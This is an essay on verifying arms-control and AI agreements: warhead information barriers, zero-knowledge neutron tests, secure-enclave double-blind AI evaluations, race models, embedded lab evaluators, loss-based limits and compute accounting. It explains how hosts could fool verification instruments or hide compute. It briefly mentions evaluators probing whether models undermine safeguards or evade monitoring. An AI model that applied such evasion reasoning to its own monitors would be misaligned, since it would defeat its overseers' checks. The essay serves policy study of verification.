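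The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted to put plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring without revealing how they built their bombs. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the negotiators first looked for a measurement that could not pick up anything secret, but found none. They settled on an information barrier that would test three things: whether the container held plutonium, whether it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as both countries' weapons plutonium does), and whether the mass was above a minimum agreed for each site.

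They decided not to test whether the object was a warhead, because such a test would have raised much greater security concerns and required a genuine warhead for comparison. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would therefore have passed. This hardly mattered for an agreement about plutonium, since plutonium under permanent monitoring can't go back into a bomb, whatever its shape. It would matter a lot in a treaty that counted warheads.

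The working group also had to decide how much undetected cheating it could tolerate. It assumed that the smallest amount that might change the strategic balance was about 1 per cent of the monitored stock. If a store held 1,000 containers and ten were fakes, inspectors would have to test about 260 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, says that the two countries were close to a model agreement by November 2001. The working group concluded in its final report that there was "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But the Bush and Putin governments were less interested in the project than their predecessors, and neither country signed an agreement to put the system to use. The working group's conclusion may also have been premature. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral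 Initiative*, a summary of a later talk by Shea, lists the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues.

Norway and the United Kingdom tried to solve the authentication problem by designing a device together. Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain is not allowed to teach it how to make them, so the designers could not use any weapons secrets. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered unit made from ordinary commercial components. It measures gamma rays and shows whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. The team wrote the software once in a high-level language and once in assembly code to learn which version a suspicious partner would find easier to check. In 2012 they tried the device on several hundred grams of plutonium at a time at Dounreay in Scotland. They then improved the analysis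 and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. The device worked in the laboratory, but the two governments still call it a research tool and expect several difficulties in using it for real inspections.

The exercises they ran alongside this work showed that a good instrument is of little help to inspectors who don't understand its surroundings. In December 2010, Norwegian experts played inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania visiting a weapons laboratory in nuclear-armed Torland. The laboratory was a real building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British hosts, instructed to put security first and volunteer nothing, gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. As a result, the inspectors could not identify possible routes for removing material, judge whether their seals would hold, or rule out that the host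 could fool the detector. They left unsure what role the building played in dismantling warheads.

Norway and Britain are allies, and both wanted to learn how to make inspections work. A separate exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011 had a similar result. It showed that participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

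### A test that never records the secret

An information barrier measures secret information and then has to guard it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a test that never measures the secret, so inspectors may read every number the equipment produces. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a warhead offered for dismantling is identical to a reference warhead.

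The equipment fires neutrons at the object, and some pass through to an array of detectors on the other side. The detectors contain superheated droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that either side could tamper with. Used in the ordinary way, they would produce a picture of the inside of the warhead. To prevent this, the host partly fills the detectors with bubbles beforehand. For a single detector position, the test works like this:

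1. The inspector selects the reference warhead, for instance at random from missiles in service, and inspectors keep watch over it from then on.
2. The two sides agree on a total, *N*max, which is the number of bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood in front of it. Suppose it is 100.
3. The inspector announces the angle and the position to measure.
4. The host knows that 30 bubbles would form there behind a genuine warhead. In private, it exposes two detectors to neutrons until each contains about 70, and then covers them so that nobody can count the bubbles.
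5. The inspector chooses which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
6. After the exposure, both sides count the bubbles. If the item is genuine, each detector shows about 70 + 30 = 100.

At another position, a genuine warhead might let through enough neutrons for 80 bubbles, so the host would start with 20 and the total would again be 100. The finished picture is flat, with 100 bubbles at every position. The inspector knew in advance that matching items would give this result, so the inspector learns that these items match but nothing about what is inside them.

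Now suppose the host submits a fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 45 bubbles. The host could prepare a detector with 55 bubbles to suit the fake, but it doesn't know where the inspector will put that detector.

| Bubbles the host starts with | Reference shows | Fake shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in both detectors | 100 | 115 | Caught |
| 55 in both detectors | 85 | 100 | Caught |
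| 70 and 55, and the inspector puts the 55 behind the fake | 100 | 100 | The fake passes |
| 70 and 55, and the inspector puts the 55 behind the reference | 85 | 115 | Caught |

The host has at most an even chance of getting the fake through a single test. If the inspector repeats the test with new detectors, that chance falls to one in four after two rounds and one in 32 after five. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after the fifth round.

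In practice the counts vary, because neutrons arrive at random. A total that averages 100 will typically vary by about 10 (its square root), so a reading of 115 would prove little. With an average of 1,000, the typical variation is only about 32, so the same fake would stand out at 1,150. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a computer simulation that used an average of 1,000 to test fakes of an unclassified object, in which lead replaced the tungsten rings. The test was strict enough to flag one genuine item in 20, which inspectors would then test again. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes.

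The random variation could also reveal the secret. If the host started with exactly 70 bubbles every time, only the other 30 would vary, so the total would vary by about 5 or 6 instead of 10. After enough readings, an inspector could work out the 30 from the spread. The starting number must therefore vary in the same random way as the measurement.

The secrecy also depends on the host's honesty. When a fake produces counts other than 100, those counts reveal something about how it differs from a real warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

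### From cubes to warheads

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with seven detectors, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They added up ten exposures to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles. When the hidden pattern of cubes matched the reference, the counts scattered around that total as expected by chance. Of the four fakes they then tried, three showed up clearly: one with left and right swapped, one with an extra steel cube, and one missing a steel cube. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was less clear. A matching pattern would give a result that unusual about 13 times in 1,000, so they recommended a stricter threshold or more tests for differences of that size.

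They also worked out what a host could gain by submitting many fakes at once. Suppose nine out of ten items are fakes, and the host prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference warhead. One time in ten, the inspector will give the reference the right set, and everything will pass. Otherwise at least one item gets the wrong set. If the test misses that a tenth of the time, the host escapes detection with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second full test would reduce this to about 4 per cent.

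This shows only that the items match each other. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in September 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, found that the items could all match and still be indistinguishable from an empty container. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that is certain to be genuine. Taking one from a missile in service makes a fake less likely but does not rule it out. The panel did see value in letting the inspector choose the detectors at the last minute, because hosts normally control the measurement to protect their secrets, which leaves inspectors with little confidence in the result.

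Neutron pictures can also miss a change of material. At the energy used in these tests, neutrons split uranium-235, which bombs need, about as readily as the much more common uranium-238. Other researchers have therefore developed methods that can distinguish isotopes. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) describes one that hides the object's shape and composition. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an experiment with an encrypting filter in the beam, so that the detector records only the combined effect of the filter and the object.

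*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the inspector make the detectors and privately record how each one scatters laser light. Nobody can copy this pattern, so the host can't substitute its own detectors. The host may X-ray the detectors and pick some at random to destroy and examine. If one of ten detectors contained something forbidden and the host took five apart, it would have an even chance of finding it. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes having a neural network judge the measurements while they remain encrypted, but according to the same paper, nobody has fully worked out an ideal protocol after decades of research.

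### Running code on somebody else's secrets

When a check involves data, both sides can read the program that performs it. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has arranged several such checks. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes one at the video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote their code using made-up data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the site's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion could have rejected the question, and a company with that power could approve only questions whose answers it expects to like.

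Only Dailymotion had secrets to protect in that case, but when outsiders test an AI model, both sides do. The testers want to hide their questions, because a developer that saw them could train the model to pass. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In 2024 OpenMined tried to protect both at once, working with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

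They used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even its owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both organisations read and approved the code, and could check from the fingerprint that the enclave was running that code. The model and the questions then went into the enclave over encrypted connections, the result went to the researcher who had started the test, and the enclave shut down.

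| Party | What it contributed | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-2, an old public model, standing in for one of its own | The code and a log of what happened, but not the questions |
| UK institute | Five rows of a public biology dataset, standing in for confidential tests | The code, the log and the design of the model, but not its weights |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Microsoft's cloud, Nvidia's chips and both companies' services for confirming the fingerprint | Encrypted data only, if the enclave worked as intended |

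Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The experiment showed that two organisations could approve a shared computation fairly quickly, but not that either would risk a real secret, since the model and the questions were already public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test missed the central goal for this reason.

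Google took that risk in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, used unreleased prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. Neither institute saw the model's weights, and Google did not see their prompts.

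The testers still had to take several things on trust. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and if these leak, somebody could forge the fingerprint. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret. Google wanted to keep some of its code private too. OpenMined's software can confirm that hidden code uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that rebuilding Gemini to allow this check would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code went unchecked. They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

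An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against the user. In this test the cloud company was Google, and Google's services also signed and checked the fingerprint, so AVERI was relying partly on the company it was hiding its prompts from. That may be reasonable between organisations on good terms, each with a reputation to protect, but a government would hardly rely on a rival in this way.

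### What a perfect instrument would still give away

Even if nobody could rig the instrument and it leaked nothing beyond its answer, that answer might be the information a country needs to hide. In interwar Britain, for example, a perfect information barrier that showed only whether stocks of war material would last three months would still have revealed the shortage the government was hiding.

Several answers together can also reveal more than any one of them. Suppose that B's container holds between zero and eight kilograms of plutonium, and A may ask whether it holds more than four, then more than two or more than six, depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions A knows the amount to within 250 grams. The two sides can prevent this through flow governance, by fixing the questions in the treaty. They could also use differential privacy, which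 adds carefully measured random error to answers so that nobody can reconstruct an individual record. Trask and colleagues recommend it for statistics about many people, but it is less useful to an inspector who needs a reliable answer about one container.

An information barrier hides its readings, so it also hides the reason for a failure. If it wrongly fails one genuine warhead in 20 at random, inspectors can clear most of those by testing again. But if a fault makes the same genuine warhead fail every time, the inspectors see only a red light, and the host can't prove the warhead is genuine without opening it.

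The instrument can test only what the host puts in front of it. A hundred warheads may all pass while another 20 sit in an undeclared tunnel. Finding the tunnel still takes satellites, spies or inspectors free to look around, all of which collect the collateral information that the instrument was meant to avoid.

Within these limits, the methods can weaken the trade-off a good deal even if they are imperfect. In the worked example, no deal was possible when *a* was 1, because the inspections needed to deter B also made A too strong. If an instrument reveals only a quarter of the collateral information that A's own inspectors would gather, a deal becomes possible, provided that the instrument catches at least 82 per cent of the attempts to arm that those inspectors would catch but A's satellites would miss. But if B can rig the instrument, A has to rely on its satellites, which are too weak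 to support a deal. B also has to believe that the instrument doesn't leak, just as it would with a neutral inspector.

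## Can rival AI laboratories check one another?

For an AI laboratory, showing a rival that it is keeping to a limit is different from showing how capable its systems are. Suppose two companies agree to train nothing stronger than their current models until they can monitor those models reliably. To trust the deal, each company needs to know that the other hasn't secretly started a forbidden training run. It doesn't need to know how well the other's models write code or what the other plans to release next.

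Evidence about whether a company is keeping to the limit makes secret cheating less advantageous, as checking does in the missile example. The effect of evidence about capability is harder to predict. A company that learns it is far behind may give up the race or take bigger risks to catch up, and one that learns its rival is close may cut corners to stay ahead.

### A race in which knowledge can be dangerous

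Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the scoring rule as a team's capability minus its level of safety, with the highest score winning. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is also the chance that its system does not cause a disaster.

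Suppose winning is worth 1 to a lab, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. Lab A has a capability of 0.8 and Lab B has 0.7, and both know this. If A chose a safety level of 0.3, meaning a 0.3 chance of avoiding disaster, B could win by choosing just under 0.2. B would then have nearly a 0.2 chance of an outcome worth 1, which is better than a 0.3 chance of one worth 0.5. B stops gaining from undercutting A only when A lowers its safety level to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If B's capability were only 0.3, A could be completely safe and still win.

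Now suppose each lab knows only its own capability, and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each lab sets its safety at two-thirds of its capability, so A chooses about 0.53 however strong B really is.

| Capabilities of the two labs | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 47% | 80% |
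| 0.8 and 0.3 | 47% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In this example, labs that didn't know their own capability would take no risks, because a better chance of winning would not be worth the added danger. Complete knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 42 per cent. But real labs already know roughly how good their own systems are, so it is more useful to compare the two columns of the table, where sharing makes the race safer on average. That result also depends on the assumptions. If labs valued a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster, and capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, sharing would raise the average risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

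*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that discover a wide gap compete less and states that discover a narrow one compete more. A lab therefore can't tell whether publishing its capabilities will increase or reduce competition unless it knows how its rival compares. The paper also finds that more decisive races, in which a small lead does more to improve the chance of victory, are usually more dangerous.

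*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which human players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Learning that it is behind could therefore push a lab towards risk, while learning that a rival has behaved safely could encourage it to do the same. However, the players were not running AI companies, and the game was much simpler than the real race.

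Timing matters for limits as it did for missile factories. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's progress only when a system is deployed. The longer a firm can secretly use a system internally, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Checking only released products could therefore come too late.

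### Showing only if the other side shows

A lab that opens its records first may get nothing back. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both disclose, but if only one discloses, it loses 2 and its rival gains 4. If neither discloses, both get 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so neither discloses.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, 2023) studies players who can commit to disclosing information only if the other side does too. In this example, a lab that makes the conditional commitment gets 3 if its rival also makes it and 0 if its rival refuses, so it risks nothing. The paper gives conditions under which such commitments lead to an efficient outcome without a mediator, including in some cases where unconditional disclosure would not.

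In some game theory models, the players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing it may be impractical. Two companies could instead give their records to an intermediary that would release both sets or neither.

Conditional disclosure removes the danger of disclosing first, but somebody still has to check that the records are genuine. Sharing capability information can also still be harmful. In the race example, if the labs with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 exchanged figures simultaneously and honestly, they would raise the chance of disaster from 47 to 80 per cent. They would do better to exchange evidence about the limit.

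### Evaluators at the next desk

AI companies have started to give access to outsiders, but not to rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He described this as the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

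Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to examine information the public can't see and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

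METR's first big report under this kind of access came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, including about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old rate.

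Readers could check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

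The access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had trouble reaching the second conclusion.

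On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which details the pilot's terms. These terms differ in several ways from those of METR's assessment at Anthropic.

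| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Test scores of unreleased models, training metrics and staff interviews, but no use of the unreleased models | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Requests for more | Anthropic may decline | OpenAI may decline, and Transluce will publish what it asked for |
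| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) especially emphasizes the organization's right to tell the public about the limits of its access.

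In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### Would a rival believe them?

The embedded evaluators and the company they evaluate see the most. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive Transluce's full findings. Rival laboratories get the same redacted report as everyone else.

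For now, this arrangement would do little to help a rival check a limit. Most of the evaluators are studying how dangerous the models are or how well the safeguards work, and no two companies have a joint limit to check. If two companies did agree on one, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would make violations harder to expose, because a lab that wanted to cheat secretly would use a model it had not released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related argument that evaluators should work inside labs because tests of a finished model miss what happens during training and internal use.

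A rival would also question whether the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially to act as a check, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab employees. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Those findings are some evidence of independence, but they don't address the concern that Anthropic can withdraw access, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

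A single evaluator working inside several rivals could compare their private figures without passing them on. METR is well placed to do this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it now has staff working at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. But each company would have to trust that its secrets weren't reaching the others. METR limits its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). This protects the companies but makes cross-checking harder, as at the IAEA.

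The redactions show that how much a report must withhold depends heavily on the question it answers. To judge how quickly a company is improving, METR needed training metrics, forecasts and researchers' opinions, much of which would have been valuable to a competitor. If the companies had agreed not to start a training run above a certain size, an evaluator could have examined the same records and published only whether a run of that size had taken place. Instead, METR's readers learned that Anthropic was speeding up, which in the race models can make rivals more reckless, and got no assurance that Anthropic would stop at any point.

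### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs could base a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next fragment of text. Models learn to make these predictions in pretraining, the first stage of building them. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a lower loss means better predictions.

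Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that rival labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The article gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

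On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in an essay that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards in place. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage to itself. The Rupture Brief notes that the essay named no outside verifier. Such a pause could be credible evidence of restraint, but only if rivals could confirm it, since a lab that never paused could make the same claim.

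Publishing its loss figures put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, noted that the curve included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Both companies disclosed their capabilities before either had accepted a limit.

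Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's capability index, a score that combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures, including those for OpenAI's models.

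| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the measured loss by altering the mix of training material or the format of the test. The third is that a cap on loss would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. A lab could then honestly report that it had stayed within the limit while its models became much more capable.

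Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Suppose the limit is 0.80, and one model has a loss of 0.78 on tidy, repetitive code and 0.86 on older, messier code. The company's choice of test code then determines whether the model meets the limit, and outsiders cannot tell from the published result whether the company has complied.

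An evaluator could fix part of this by giving every lab the same test, on text that none of them had seen, perhaps using an enclave like the one in the OpenMined demonstration to keep both the test and the models secret. But the test would still miss reinforcement learning. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. McCandlish disclosed in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, in single runs of less than 10²⁶ operations. A cap of that size on a single run would have allowed them.

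Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants evaluators inside the labs. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they would be harder to check without exposing secrets. When METR studied the speed of research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Perplexity is attractive partly because it reveals so little, but this also makes it weak evidence of restraint.

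### Agreements among competitors

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. The American Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering might endanger the public.

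There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. Better ways to check one another would have helped them keep such an agreement, just as they would help firms fix prices.

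Exchanging information can raise antitrust problems even without an agreement to slow down, because competitors who know each other's costs, capacity and release dates can more easily avoid competing. Having an independent evaluator report only whether each company complied is safer than a meeting where rivals compare plans. But it doesn't make the limit itself lawful, and a court would consider what the companies agreed to do as well as what they told each other.

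Trade-secret law also discourages labs from sharing their methods with rivals. It protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lab that gave a rival its training methods without conditions could lose the protection. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator avoids this problem, but the evaluator's employees can later take jobs with a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for assessors.

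A government could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself. Companies may lawfully lobby for such a law even if they hope it will hurt their competitors, as the Supreme Court held in a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

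The main reply to Sacks is that the rules would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. The strength of that reply depends on the form of the limit. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. A fixed ceiling on capability would let the follower catch up completely. A 90-day wait that applied only to models stronger than anything yet built would cut the lead to about three months. If every company had to wait 90 days before each of its own new generations, the leader would stay six months ahead. Fixed costs favor large companies under any of these rules, since a $50 million assessment is 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion budget and 10 per cent of a $500 million one.

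A leading laboratory's sincerity is easier to judge from the limit it proposes than from its willingness to be inspected, because it might accept inspection under a rule that kept its rivals behind. A laboratory that is behind has less reason than the leader to object to a ceiling, or to a rule that exempts small developers from the most expensive requirements.

The leader could also offer the follower something in return for accepting a limit. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A leader in AI might share medical models or methods for making systems safe, but it would have to choose something that didn't help the follower build the technology the follower had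 agreed to give up.

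## Who would control the checking in a US–China AI agreement?

A government can enforce a limit on its own laboratories but not on its rival's. If the United States and China agreed to cap the models their companies could train, each would want evidence that the other's companies were complying. Most proposals for providing that evidence involve installing chips, sensors and software in both countries' data centers. Whoever controls this equipment might use it to learn more than the agreement allows, or to shut down a rival's computers. China has particular reason to worry, because American companies design the leading AI chips and many Chinese data centers use them.

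The two countries have no such agreement, and proposals for one differ widely in ambition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists milder sample rules, such as keeping a model's written reasoning clear enough for people to monitor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious danger, before releasing it widely.

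### From a limit to a checkable claim

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting every stage of training, without first passing agreed safety tests. No inspector can watch everybody, so the rule has to be turned into a set of narrower claims. The operator of a large data center might declare that it has 100,000 chips, that it used them for twelve days in March to train a particular model with particular code and data, and that it used them for the rest of the month to answer customers' questions.

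Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, divide the checking of such declarations into four tasks. Inspectors must check that the model came from the declared training, that it has the properties its developer claims, that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did, and that no undeclared data center exists.

Accounting for everything the chips did requires precision. A hundred thousand H100s, running at a realistic 40 per cent of their top speed, perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The table shows how long a secret run would take if the operator hid part of that capacity.

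| Capacity the operator can hide | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10% | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1% | 8 years | 29 days |

Under a cap of 10²⁶, inspectors could leave 1 per cent of the capacity unexplained without much risk. Under the stricter cap that Scher and colleagues want, the same gap would let the operator break the rule every month. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly, which would weaken a loose cap, and that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss.

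### Counting and locating chips

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. A registry could list every advanced chip with its serial number, owner and location. Manufacturers' sales records would provide a first draft, and inspectors could compare it with the chips they found in data centers.

A chip can also help to show where it is. A server at a known location sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. The owner of a smuggled chip can make it seem farther from the server by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

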